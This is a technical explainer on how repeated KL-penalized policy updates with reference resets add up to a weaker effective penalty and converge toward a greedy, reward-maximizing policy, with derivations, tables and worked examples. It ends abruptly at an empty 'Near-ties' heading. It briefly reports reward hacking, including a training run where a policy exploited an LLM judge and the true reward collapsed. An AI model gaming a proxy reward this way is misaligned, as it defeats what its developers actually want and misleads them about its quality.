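# Why chained trust-region steps converge to unregularized reward maximization

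## Background: reward, KL divergence and updates measured from the latest policy

A trust-region method trains a model through a series of limited updates. Each update raises the model's expected reward while keeping the new model close to an older one, called the reference model. Closeness usually means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The reference can stay the same throughout training, or it can be the model produced by the latest update. In the second case, the objective limits how far each update moves the model, but no term keeps the final model close to the first.

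### Policies, rewards and KL divergence

A policy is a probability distribution over responses given a prompt (in robotics and games, over actions given a state), so a language model is a policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats a complete response as a single choice. The model receives a prompt x, produces a response y, and gets a numerical reward r(x, y). This simplification fits training on one-shot answers but leaves out tasks in which an early action changes later situations. Training starts from a base policy, π_0, typically a pretrained model that is already fairly capable. The usual aim is to raise the expected reward E_π[r], the average reward of responses drawn from the policy π.

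For a given prompt, the responses with the highest reward form the optimal set, A*. A greedy policy puts all its probability on that set, so no policy has a higher expected reward. If several responses tie for the highest reward, there are infinitely many greedy policies, because a policy can split its probability among them in any proportion.

The KL divergence of a distribution p from a distribution q is the average, under p, of the logarithm of the ratio between them:

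KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose q is a fair coin and p is a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Then

KL(p‖q) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats

KL(q‖p) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats

The order can therefore matter a great deal. If p lands heads every time, KL(p‖q) rises only to ln 2, about 0.69, while KL(q‖p) is infinite, because q produces tails half the time and p never does. Likewise, when an update drops a response entirely, the KL divergence is finite if the new policy comes first in the formula and infinite if the old policy does. KL divergence also violates the triangle inequality (the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route), which is another reason not to think of it as a distance.

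### A penalty with a fixed reference

The standard way to use KL divergence in language-model training is to subtract it from the reward:

maximize E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_0)

Here the penalty measures divergence from the reference policy π_0, and the KL coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted per nat of divergence. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 book on the theory of deep learning, describes β as the price of moving away from the reference and the optimized policy as the reference tilted toward high-reward responses.

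Suppose a base policy chooses between two responses with equal probability, and the first earns a reward of 1 and the second 0. A policy's score is its expected reward minus β times its KL divergence from the base policy, with β = 1. The base policy scores 0.5. Always giving the better response earns the full reward of 1 but incurs a KL penalty of 0.69, so it scores only 0.31. The best policy gives the better response with a probability of about 0.73 and scores 0.62. If the optimizer works, the policy will stay at 0.73 however long training runs. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy picks the better response more than 99.99 percent of the time.

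Developers use the KL penalty mainly because the reward is usually a stand-in for what they want. They want good answers, but they compute the score of a reward model, a rule that checks the final answer, or the verdict of another language model acting as judge. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call all of these "proxy reward". In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers sample pairs of responses from an initial model, human annotators pick the better of each pair, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Its scores are therefore somewhat reliable for the kind of response that the initial model writes. On very different responses its errors can be large, and a policy that maximizes the score will exploit them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement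 Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason RLHF typically includes the penalty. In one of the training runs that Ackermann and colleagues report, on grade-school mathematics problems with a language model as judge, the policy learned to exploit the judge and the true reward collapsed.

The other reason to use the penalty is that it stabilizes training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), Nvidia's report on long reinforcement-learning runs with a small reasoning model, credits the penalty with keeping the model's outputs varied. A policy that settles early on a narrow set of answers stops exploring and loses its training signal. Nvidia kept the penalty for this purpose even though most of the rewards came from automatic correctness checks, which raise less concern about a faulty reward model.

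Ackermann and colleagues note that penalizing divergence from a fixed reference slows training and may not improve results, and that some recent projects with rule-based rewards have dropped the penalty. According to Huang and colleagues, if a policy trained with a fixed reference is to come within some small amount of the maximum reward, β has to shrink in proportion to that amount, and a penalty that weak does little to steady the optimization.

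### Moving the reference

The alternative keeps the penalty and moves the policy to which it refers. At step t the latest policy π_t takes the place of π_0:

π_{t+1} = the policy π that maximizes E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_t)

This update is a KL-proximal step, and replacing the reference with the latest trained policy is a reference reset. In the coin example, the first step again ends at 0.73. After a reset, the KL penalty is measured from 0.73, so it no longer counts the change the policy has already made. With the same β = 1, the second step ends at about 0.88 and the third at about 0.95.

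Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO; Schulman et al., 2015) keeps each new policy close to the one before it. In some forms of iterative preference optimization, developers collect comparisons between the current model's responses, train on them, and then use the resulting model as the reference for the next round. In long reinforcement-learning runs, engineers sometimes reset the reference by hand every so often. An Nvidia team did this because the KL term had come to dominate the training objective and the updates were shrinking.

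Huang and colleagues describe a general method, Approximate Policy Mirror Descent, that repeatedly resets the reference and approximately solves the penalized problem. Simplified versions of several popular algorithms are instances of it, including the methods Moonshot used to train its Kimi models. Huang and colleagues argue that a strong penalty keeps every subproblem easy to solve, while the resets let the improvements add up.

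The fixed penalty kept the policy close to π_0, where the proxy reward was somewhat reliable, and it also provided stability. Measuring the penalty from π_t instead preserves the stability, but staying close to π_t doesn't ensure that the proxy reward is reliable unless someone refits it to responses from π_t. Ackermann and colleagues mention this option and note that it can be costly.

A single training run can contain more than one "old" policy, which makes training recipes easy to misread. The objective in *Scaling Up RL* has two. The first is the policy that generated the current batch of responses, which changes constantly and enters through a ratio that corrects for the age of the data. The second is the reference policy in the KL penalty, which stays fixed until a reset. For our purposes, a run has a fixed reference if its penalty still refers to π_0, even when its batches come from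 the latest policy. Huang and colleagues also distinguish anchoring the optimization from reweighting old samples, even where the same policy serves both purposes.

A hard limit on KL divergence can replace the penalty and its coefficient β. At each step, the optimizer then maximizes expected reward among policies whose KL divergence from the reference is at most ε. These policies form the trust region. Schulman and colleagues first derived a penalized update that guarantees performance never falls, then switched to a hard limit because the penalty coefficient from their theory would have made the steps very small.

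The two forms respond differently to the reward. Suppose the better response in the coin example earned 0.01 instead of 1. The penalized step would raise its probability only from 0.5 to about 0.5025, because there is little to gain. A hard-limited step would still move as far as its limit allows, as it would with a reward of 1. Lazić, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration*, point out that many authors treat the limit as a practical version of the penalty, and show that the difference matters when the reward estimates are noisy. The direction of the divergence often differs too. TRPO limits KL(π_t‖π), with the old policy first, whereas the penalized step above uses KL(π‖π_t).

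A third device is clipping, the default in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), one of the most widely used algorithms of this family. Clipping removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set ratio. Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) found in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* that it does not bound the size of an update. They also tested PPO with clipping on a small problem with 100 actions, where one action was worth 1 on average, half were worth nothing and the rest were worth about 0.5. In about half of the runs, PPO got stuck on the actions worth about 0.5. They note that most theoretical work on PPO concerns the version with the penalty KL(π‖π_t) instead, because that version is closely connected to a well-understood optimization method. A theorem about exact KL-proximal steps therefore applies to clipped PPO only by analogy.

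### Origins in convex optimization

That well-understood method is mirror descent, and it has an older relative, the proximal point method. Both come from convex optimization, the study of minimizing bowl-shaped functions. (Maximizing a reward is the same as minimizing its negative, so the change of direction is harmless.)

The proximal point method goes back to Martinet (1970), in *Brève communication. Régularisation d'inéquations variationnelles par approximations successives*. Rockafellar (1976), in *Monotone Operators and the Proximal Point Algorithm*, extended Martinet's convergence results to a much larger class of problems. To minimize a function f, the method starts at some point z_0 and repeatedly solves an easier problem:

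z_{k+1} = the point z that minimizes f(z) + (1/(2c_k)) ‖z − z_k‖²

The second term penalizes movement from the current point, and a larger c_k weakens the penalty. For example, if f(z) = z²/2, c_k = 1 and the starting point is 8, each step halves the current value, so the sequence runs 8, 4, 2, 1 and on toward the minimum at 0. If the penalty were always measured from the starting point, every step would give 4.

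Suppose a step from some point leads back to that same point. The penalty and its slope are both zero there, so if f still sloped downhill, a small move would lower the total and the step would not have returned to the same point. The point must therefore minimize f itself. Rockafellar proved that the sequence converges to a minimizer if one exists and the penalties do not grow without bound. This holds even when each step is slightly wrong, as long as the errors have a finite sum. Under a further regularity condition, weaker penalties give faster convergence, but the limit minimizes f either way. The penalty is there to make each subproblem well behaved, not to keep the sequence near z_0.

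Separately, Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin developed mirror descent. Nemirovski (2012), in *Tutorial on Mirror Descent*, dates the general scheme to 1979, and the usual citation is their 1983 book. Their original formulation moves back and forth between two mathematical spaces and is hard to motivate. Beck and Teboulle (2003), in *Mirror descent and nonlinear projected subgradient methods for convex optimization*, showed that each step has a simpler equivalent form, which is to replace f with its straight-line approximation at the current point, add a penalty on movement, and minimize the sum. The penalty need not be the squared distance. When the unknown is a list of probabilities, they proposed using the KL divergence from the current point as the penalty. This suits the problem because the updated probabilities stay positive and sum to one without any correction, and the guaranteed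 rate of convergence hardly worsens as the number of options grows.

Reinforcement learning researchers adopted this kind of penalty for a separate reason. The lecture notes *Policy Gradient Methods for RL in General Spaces* (2025) explain that when a neural network represents the policy, a small change in the network's weights can produce a large change in its behavior. Penalizing the change in the policy, rather than the change in its weights, avoids this problem. Schulman and colleagues remarked that their penalized update resembles mirror descent, and Lazić and colleagues describe the step with KL(π‖π_t) as mirror descent applied separately in each state.

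For a single prompt with a fixed reward, mirror descent and the proximal point method with a KL penalty take exactly the same step. Mirror descent uses a linear approximation of the expected reward, while the proximal point method uses the expected reward itself. These are identical here because the expected reward, Σ π(y) r(y), is already linear in the policy. This stops being true in tasks with many successive actions, where the policy also determines which states come up. For those tasks, Schulman and colleagues optimize an approximation that holds the frequency of each state at its old value.

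In this tradition, the penalty is a tool for reaching the minimum of the unpenalized function. People training language models adopted nearly the same formula because they wanted to stay near a particular policy. Once the reference policy starts to move, it is no longer obvious which purpose the penalty serves. Each step maximizes reward minus a penalty measured from a different policy, so no single step's objective describes where training ends up. We therefore need to work out what the whole chain of steps maximizes.

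## How T steps with coefficient β equal one step with coefficient β/T

If the reward stays fixed and the optimizer solves every step exactly, T steps with coefficient β produce the same policy as a single step from π_0 with coefficient β/T. That policy maximizes expected reward minus β/T times the KL divergence from π_0. The derivation below treats one prompt at a time and assumes that the policy can be any distribution over responses, which is only roughly true of a neural network.

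### The solution of one step

A KL-proximal step maximizes E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_t). Written as a sum over responses, the objective is

Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_t(y) ) ] = β Σ π(y) log( π_t(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y) )

The product π_t(y) exp(r(y)/β) is almost a policy, except that its values don't sum to one. Dividing by their total, Z_t = Σ π_t(y) exp(r(y)/β), turns it into one:

π*(y) = π_t(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z_t

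In terms of π*, the objective becomes

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_t) = β log Z_t − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative for every other policy, so π* is the only maximizer. The step is therefore

π_{t+1} ∝ π_t exp(r/β)

where ∝ means "equal up to the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one". *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves the result in the same way (its β is the inverse of the one here) and points out that any other policy π falls short of the best score by exactly β KL(π‖π*).

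The step multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If one response earns 1 more than another, the step multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by exp(1/β). Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes nothing, because the rescaling cancels it. A response with zero probability stays at zero however high its reward.

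### Repeating the step

The second step starts from π_1 ∝ π_0 exp(r/β) and multiplies by the same factor again, which gives π_2 ∝ π_0 exp(2r/β). After T steps,

π_T(y) = π_0(y) exp(T r(y)/β) / (Z_0 Z_1 ⋯ Z_{T−1})

The intermediate policies have all canceled, and only the base policy and T copies of the reward remain. A single step from π_0 with some other coefficient β′ would give π_0 exp(r/β′), up to scaling. The two agree when β′ = β/T. The final policy of the chain is therefore the one that maximizes

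E_π[r] − (β/T) KL(π‖π_0)

and β/T is its effective coefficient. In the coin example, single steps from the fair coin with coefficients of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 end at 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95, exactly where the three steps with β = 1 ended.

It may seem odd that a full penalty at every step adds up to a weak one. The reason is visible in the second step. Since log π_1 = log π_0 + r/β − log Z_0, its penalty expands to

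−β KL(π‖π_1) = −β KL(π‖π_0) + E_π[r] − β log Z_0

Moving the reference from π_0 to π_1 thus has the same effect as leaving it at π_0 and adding a second copy of the reward. The second step maximizes 2E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_0), and the third maximizes 3E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_0). The coefficient on the reward grows by one with each step, while the coefficient on the KL penalty stays at β.

If the reference stays fixed, every round maximizes the same objective. That objective has only one maximizer, so every round returns π_1.

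This result is standard in work on mirror descent, and several papers from 2026 restate it for current training methods. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove it by induction as Theorem 11 of *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*. Their method, BOLT, samples responses from the reference policy, weights each one by exp(r/β)/Z, and fits the model to the weighted sample with supervised fine-tuning. In the iterative version, the fitted model becomes the next reference. After K exact rounds, the model is the optimum relative to π_0 at what they call an effective temperature of β/K.

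Ackermann and colleagues derive the same formula by substitution in Appendix E of their paper. They label the initial policy π¹, so their expression for the k-th policy, read literally, counts one step too many, but this doesn't affect the conclusion. *D-IMPL* (2026) gives the result for black-box optimization, in which a program can evaluate a function but not inspect it. In that setting, H exact steps of strength λ recover the target of one step of strength λH.

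### An example with three responses

Suppose a base model gives a poor answer 90 percent of the time, a fair one 9 percent and a good one 1 percent. The rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, and β = 1. The formula gives these policies:

| Steps T | Same policy in one step with | Poor | Fair | Good | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.055 |
| 1 | β = 1 | 0.837 | 0.138 | 0.025 | 0.094 |
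| 2 | β = 0.5 | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 | 0.161 |
| 5 | β = 0.2 | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.426 | 0.584 |
| 10 | β = 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.057 | 0.939 | 0.968 |

A run with a fixed reference and β = 1 would stay at the second row, with an expected reward of 0.094.

Every step multiplies the odds of the good answer over the poor one by e, about 2.72. The odds start at 1 to 90, and the good answer overtakes the poor one in the fifth step. The fair answer's probability more than triples and then falls below its starting value, although its reward never changes. A response gains probability in a step only if its reward exceeds β log Z_t, and this threshold rises as the policy improves. The threshold passes the fair answer's reward of 0.5 in the fifth step, and from then on the fair answer's probability falls.

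Expected reward also rises unevenly across steps. Shu and colleagues show that it increases with T/β at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the current policy. The base model nearly always gives the poor answer, so the variance is low at first and the first step adds only 0.039, compared with 0.168 for the fifth. Someone who saw only the first two steps might conclude that β = 1 allows only small improvements.

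### Stopping as the regularizer

The pattern in the table's second column holds for every chain of this kind. A chain with resets produces the same policies, in the same order, as optimizing against a fixed reference with progressively weaker penalties. The final policy depends only on the ratio T/β. A developer who raises β from 1 to 10 to be safe, but then trains for 100 steps instead of 10, gets the same final policy.

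The coefficient therefore determines how far the policy moves per step, while its final distance from π_0 also depends on when training stops. To aim for an effective coefficient β_eff, Shu and colleagues choose the whole number of rounds nearest to β/β_eff. The rounding shifts each log-probability by at most the range of the rewards divided by 2β. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 1, no probability is off by more than a factor of about 1.65. With β = 10 the factor is 1.05, so smaller steps make it possible to match β_eff more closely.

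Early stopping is also a familiar substitute for a KL penalty in ordinary RLHF. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping the run at a chosen KL threshold. In a reset chain with a fixed reward, though, only stopping keeps the policy near π_0.

Ackermann and colleagues also describe a fixed-reference run that matches a reset chain stage by stage. Its penalty is always measured from the initial policy, but the coefficient in stage i is β/i. If the optimizer converges in every stage, both runs end each stage at the same policy. The trained models differed, and because the optima are identical, the difference must come from how the optimization proceeds.

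The equivalence ignores how hard it is to find each optimum, which is the main reason to take many steps instead of one. To go from the base model in the example to the last row of the table in one step, an optimizer that works from samples, as BOLT does, must give each good answer a weight of about 94, and good answers make up only 1 percent of the sample. Shu and colleagues measure the loss of precision by an effective sample size, the number of samples divided by their average squared weight. For 1,000 samples from the base model, it is about 11. If the optimizer instead takes ten steps and draws 1,000 new samples before each, the effective sample size is at least 850 at every step. Huang and colleagues likewise note that their method can reach the same performance with a stronger penalty if the number of resets rises in proportion.

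In a real run, T is the number of times the reference was reset and the policy then reached the new optimum. More passes over the same stored samples bring the model closer to the current target but don't change the target, so T is usually far smaller than the number of gradient updates. If engineers reset the reference before the optimizer has finished, the number of resets overstates how far the run has come.

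### Steps of different sizes

Nothing in the derivation requires the same coefficient at every step. If step t uses β_t, it multiplies the policy by exp(r/β_t), and the exponents add:

π_T ∝ π_0 exp( r Σ 1/β_t ), so 1/β_eff = Σ 1/β_t

with the sum running from t = 0 to T − 1. Coefficients combine like electrical resistors in parallel. Each additional step lowers the effective coefficient, even one with a very heavy penalty, though it may lower it by very little.

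If this sum grows without limit, the effective coefficient falls to zero and the chain approaches a greedy policy. The next section works out which greedy policy it approaches, and how fast. If the sum stays finite, the chain stops short of a greedy policy. For example, if the coefficient doubles at every step, so that β_t = β·2^t, the sum is (1/β)(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …), which never exceeds 2/β. However many of these steps the chain takes, it moves the policy no further than two steps with coefficient β would. In the three-response example, the policy would approach the T = 2 row, where the model still gives the poor answer 74 percent of the time.

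If the coefficients increase more slowly, as with β_t = β(t + 1), the chain still converges to a greedy policy. The coefficients grow without bound, but so does the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. Matching ten steps with constant β takes 12,367 steps with this schedule. For a single prompt with a fixed reward, Rockafellar's condition that the penalties stay bounded is therefore stronger than necessary.

The limit also changes if part of the penalty keeps referring to π_0. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives π_0 a share α of the penalty and π_t the rest, so each new policy is proportional to π_0^α π_t^(1−α) exp(r/β). With a fixed reward, this chain converges to the policy that one step from π_0 would give with coefficient αβ.

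### The same recursion in preference training

Any method whose exact solution is the reference policy times an exponential of the reward behaves this way. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) shows that DiffusionNFT, a training method for diffusion models, has a solution of this form, with 2/β in place of 1/β. It concludes that repeatedly updating the reference can "accumulate tilt".

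Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a less obvious case because it never computes a reward. It trains directly on pairs of responses that annotators have compared. Underneath is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers y to y′ depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ( r(y) − r(y′) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

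A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73 percent of its comparisons. DPO replaces the unknown reward r(y) with β log( π(y)/π_t(y) ), where π_t is the reference policy, and adjusts π until this formula predicts the annotators' choices as well as possible.

"Population" DPO is the ideal case, with unlimited comparisons covering every pair of responses and a policy flexible enough to fit them. The training loss is then at its lowest only when the predicted preference probabilities equal the true ones. Because σ always increases, the differences inside it must match too. For every pair,

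β log( π(y)/π_t(y) ) − β log( π(y′)/π_t(y′) ) = r(y) − r(y′)

Moving the terms for y to one side and those for y′ to the other shows that β log( π(y)/π_t(y) ) − r(y) has the same value for all responses. Dividing by β and taking exponentials gives π ∝ π_t exp(r/β), which is again the KL-proximal step. A variant called Trust Region DPO resets the reference after each round, so T rounds give π_T ∝ π_0 exp(T r/β).

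In the three-response example, the annotators prefer the good answer to the poor one 73 percent of the time in both the first round and the tenth. By the tenth round, the model gives the good answer about 245 times as often as the poor one. Since the annotators' preference didn't change, this imbalance comes from the resets.

The equivalence is less exact with a finite dataset. If one response wins every comparison in the data, the loss keeps falling as the model raises that response's probability relative to the alternatives, so β no longer determines the size of the step.

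Under the exact recursion for iterated DPO, a uniform starting policy with β = 1 reaches the policy proportional to exp(r) after one round and the policy proportional to exp(2r) after two. From other starting policies, the chain may never pass through the exp(r) policy. This contradicts *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026), which argues that each round brings the model closer to the exp(r) policy, a claim that would make that policy the natural end point.

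### Counting the same evidence T times

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the one-step solution as an instance of Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of new evidence and rescales the result into a posterior. In their reading, π_0 is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and the optimized policy is the posterior. A large β means weak evidence and a small update.

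A reset turns the posterior into the next prior. This is normal in Bayesian updating when new evidence arrives, but here each step multiplies by exp(r/β) again with the same r. In the example, the evidence favors the good answer over the poor one by a factor of 2.72, which should move the odds from 1:90 to about 1:33. Ten steps move them to 245:1 because they count the same evidence ten times, as if it came from ten independent sources.

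Fresh preference labels in each round improve the estimate of r, but the exponent T/β would be just as large if the developers had known r perfectly from the start. The new labels therefore don't provide the kind of independent evidence that would justify raising the exponent from 1/β to T/β.

The analogy is weak because nothing outside the formula determines how strong the evidence in a reward is. Developers choose β, and Korbak and colleagues concede that their perspective offers limited guidance on such choices. One could therefore describe ten steps with β = 1 as a single valid update on evidence whose strength corresponds to β = 0.1. The double counting is an error only if the developers meant the original β to express how much they trusted the reward. In RLHF they often mean something close to this, since they set the penalty with the reward model's unreliability in mind.

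Korbak and colleagues also favored the penalty because, without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs. They call this distribution collapse and consider it a flaw even when the reward is perfect, because a language model should produce varied text. A posterior keeps some of the base model's variety, and every policy in a reset chain is a posterior for some strength of evidence. But the evidence gets stronger with each reset, and after enough resets it outweighs any prior that gives the highest-scoring outputs some probability.

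## Which greedy policy the chain reaches, and how fast

As the effective coefficient β/T falls toward zero, the chain approaches a greedy policy, but there is more than one such policy when several responses tie for the highest reward. Li and Wei (2026), in *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods*, point out that most convergence proofs for this kind of update show only that the expected reward converges. For one prompt with a fixed reward, the formula for π_T gives the limiting policy directly.

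### The base policy conditioned on the best responses

Let J(π) be the expected reward of a policy and J* the highest reward that any response to the prompt earns. Subtracting J* from every reward leaves π_T unchanged, so

π_T(y) ∝ π_0(y) exp( −T (J* − r(y)) / β )

For a response in the optimal set the exponent is zero, and the right-hand side stays at π_0(y) however large T is. For every other response it shrinks toward zero. The total therefore shrinks toward p_0, the base coverage, and the policy approaches

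π_∞(y) = π_0(y) / p_0 for y in A*, and 0 otherwise.

This is the base policy conditioned on giving a best response. One could sample from it without training by drawing from π_0 and discarding responses outside A*, which takes 1/p_0 draws on average. Huang and colleagues average 1/p_0 over prompts to measure how good a starting point the base model is.

Responses with equal reward keep their base proportions at every step. Suppose a model solves a problem with a short proof 3 percent of the time and a long proof 1 percent of the time, and a checker gives these two responses a reward of 1 and all others 0. The chain raises both probabilities but keeps their ratio at 3 to 1, so they end at 75 and 25 percent. With a pass/fail reward, the limit keeps the base model's variety among correct answers. A reward model with real-valued scores rarely produces exact ties, so usually only one response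 is optimal, and the limit policy produces it every time.

Other methods break ties differently. Li and Wei describe one, homotopic policy mirror descent, that adds a separate penalty and gradually removes it. It ends at the optimal policy with maximum entropy, which would split the two proofs evenly. The chain with resets ends at the greedy policy closest to π_0, because every greedy policy π satisfies

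KL(π‖π_0) = KL(π‖π_∞) + log(1/p_0)

and the first term on the right is zero only at π_∞. In the limit the penalty no longer costs any reward, but it still breaks ties.

### What "unregularized" leaves out

Since a response with zero base probability stays at zero, J* and A* must refer only to responses that π_0 can produce. If a better response lies outside that set, the chain converges to the best policy within it. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) covers the extreme case under a pass/fail reward. If the reference policy never succeeds on a prompt, every policy with a finite KL penalty fails too, and the optimum is the reference policy itself. Resetting the reference to that policy changes nothing, so further steps don't help.

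A language model normally gives every token some probability, so exact zeros come mostly from sampling rules that cut off unlikely tokens. They arise more naturally with continuous actions. If a base policy chooses a steering angle uniformly and only one exact angle earns a reward, the policy has zero probability of choosing that angle and the chain never finds it. If the reward instead falls off smoothly around the best angle, the policy concentrates around that angle and the expected reward approaches the maximum, even though p_0 is zero. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a policy "reference-optimal" if it does at least as well as the limit of the regularized problems. That limit can fall short of the true optimum only when the optimal actions have probability zero under the reference.

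The result depends on π_0 through the excluded responses and the tie-breaking, and both effects come from using KL divergence. Suppose the penalty were instead half the squared distance between the two lists of probabilities, with a coefficient of 1. In the coin example, the first step would reach the greedy policy. If the base policy never gave the better of two responses, the first step would move it to an even split. Li and Wei prove that a chain with the squared-distance penalty always reaches its limit in a finite number of steps. With the KL penalty, the policy converges but generally never reaches its limit (they prove this for tasks with several states as well).

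### Expected reward never falls

Each step maximizes E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_t). Leaving the policy alone would score J(π_t), with no penalty, and the new policy must score at least as much. So the reward rises by at least β KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t). The exact gain follows from taking logarithms of the update, log(π_{t+1}/π_t) = r/β − log Z_t, and averaging once under each policy:

J(π_{t+1}) − J(π_t) = β [ KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t) + KL(π_t‖π_{t+1}) ]

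In the first step of the coin example, the two divergences are 0.111 and 0.120 nats, and the reward rises by their sum, from 0.5 to 0.731. Expected reward stops rising only if the policy stops changing, which happens only when all the responses it can give earn the same reward.

The variance formula mentioned earlier gives the same result in continuous form. Write a = T/β and let a vary smoothly along the path π_a ∝ π_0 exp(a r). Each response's probability changes at the rate

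dπ_a(y)/da = π_a(y) ( r(y) − J(π_a) )

Multiplying by r(y) and summing over responses gives

dJ(π_a)/da = E[r²] − (E[r])² = Var(r)

with the averages taken under π_a. A variance is never negative.

The probability of the optimal set, p_t = π_t(A*), never falls either. Each step multiplies it by exp(J*/β)/Z_t, and Z_t, an average of exp(r/β), can't exceed exp(J*/β). Rising reward alone doesn't guarantee this. Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which the base model gives the best response with probability at least 1/6, then train on it with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm. In the first phase, the expected reward rises steadily while the probability of the best response becomes exponentially small, and recovery takes exponentially many updates. This happens even with exact gradients, and a KL penalty measured from the base model doesn't prevent it. A chain of exact KL-proximal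 steps can't fail this way because no step lowers the probability of A*.

### Two bounds on the speed

The first bound comes from tracking how the divergence KL(π_∞‖π_t) shrinks. Because the best responses keep their base proportions, this divergence is simply log(1/p_t). The multiplication rule for p_t gives

log p_{t+1} − log p_t = J*/β − log Z_t

Averaging the logarithm of the update under π_{t+1} gives log Z_t = J(π_{t+1})/β − KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t). Substituting this and multiplying by β,

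β ( log p_{t+1} − log p_t ) = J* − J(π_{t+1}) + β KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t)

The last term is never negative, so the shortfall in reward after a step is at most β times the rise in log p_t. When we add up T steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

Σ ( J* − J(π_t) ) ≤ β ( log p_T − log p_0 ) ≤ β log(1/p_0), with t running from 1 to T

The shortfalls of the whole run, however long, add up to no more than β log(1/p_0). Since the shortfall never grows, the last one is at most the average:

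J* − J(π_T) ≤ β log(1/p_0) / T

Huang and colleagues prove the same bound for many prompts at once, with log(1/p_0) averaged over the prompts. If the base model is a thousand times less likely to give a best response, the bound grows by only 6.9 β/T.

If there is a clear reward gap Δ between the best responses and the next best, convergence is eventually much faster. Each response outside A* loses ground to the best ones by a factor of at least exp(−Δ/β) per step. After T steps, the ratio of the probability outside A* to the probability inside it is at most (1 − p_0)/p_0 times exp(−TΔ/β), and therefore

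1 − π_T(A*) ≤ ( (1 − p_0)/p_0 ) exp(−TΔ/β)

Shu and colleagues give this bound and note that multiplying it by the range of the rewards also bounds the shortfall in expected reward.

In the three-response example, p_0 = 0.01, Δ = 0.5 and β = 1. The bounds compare with the actual values as follows:

| Quantity | T = 10 | T = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall in expected reward | 0.032 | 0.0002 |
| Bound from β log(1/p_0)/T | 0.461 | 0.230 |
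| Probability outside A* | 0.061 | 0.0004 |
| Bound from the reward gap | 0.667 | 0.0045 |

Both bounds hold, though at T = 20 the first is more than a thousand times too high. The second is 11 times too high in both columns because it applies a reward of 0.5 to all the non-optimal base probability, which is 99 percent, when only the fair answer, with 9 percent, has that reward. Rewards here range from 0 to 1, so the second bound also limits the shortfall, and from the eleventh step on it is tighter than the first.

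The exponential rate can't be improved. Li and Wei prove upper and lower bounds showing that, near convergence, each step multiplies the error by about exp(−Δ/β). In the example, the ratio of the fair answer's probability to the good answer's shrinks by exactly this factor at each step.

### How many steps this takes

With a pass/fail reward, the odds of a best response rise by exactly exp(Δ/β) per step, so it becomes more likely than not after about

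T ≈ (β/Δ) log(1/p_0)

steps. With more than two reward levels this estimate is on the high side, since the worst responses drop out sooner. It gives about 9 steps for the three-response example, where the good answer actually passes 50 percent in the sixth.

In many realistic settings, the chain gets close to the greedy policy in very few steps. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and β = 0.1. One exact step multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 22,000, and the model then solves the problem 96 percent of the time.

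At the other extreme, suppose the best response has a base probability of e^−100, roughly that of one particular 100-token text whose tokens each had a 37 percent chance. If Δ = β and all other responses earn the same lower reward, raising that probability to one half takes about 100 exact steps. The model gives the best response once in 22,000 attempts after 90 steps and nearly always after 110, so the expected reward would look flat for most of the run and then rise abruptly.

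The second case shouldn't be read as a forecast, because an exact step raises a response's probability even if that response has never been sampled. In practice, even a million samples per step would probably not include the best response until its probability reached about e^−14, which happens at step 86 in the exact chain. Until then, the network could raise that probability only by generalizing from other responses. Shu and colleagues stress that fitting to stored samples can shift probability among the sampled responses but can't supply a missing one.

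They also prove that if every step is exact, drawing N fresh samples before each of K steps is more likely to turn up a best response than drawing all KN samples from the base model. But I would not rely on this result where coverage is very low, because it assumes the early steps have already raised the probability of responses that the early samples missed. Their version of the result for inexact steps subtracts the error in the sampling policy from the probability of a best response, so when that probability is 1 percent, an error of 1 percent leaves no guarantee.

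### Near-ties

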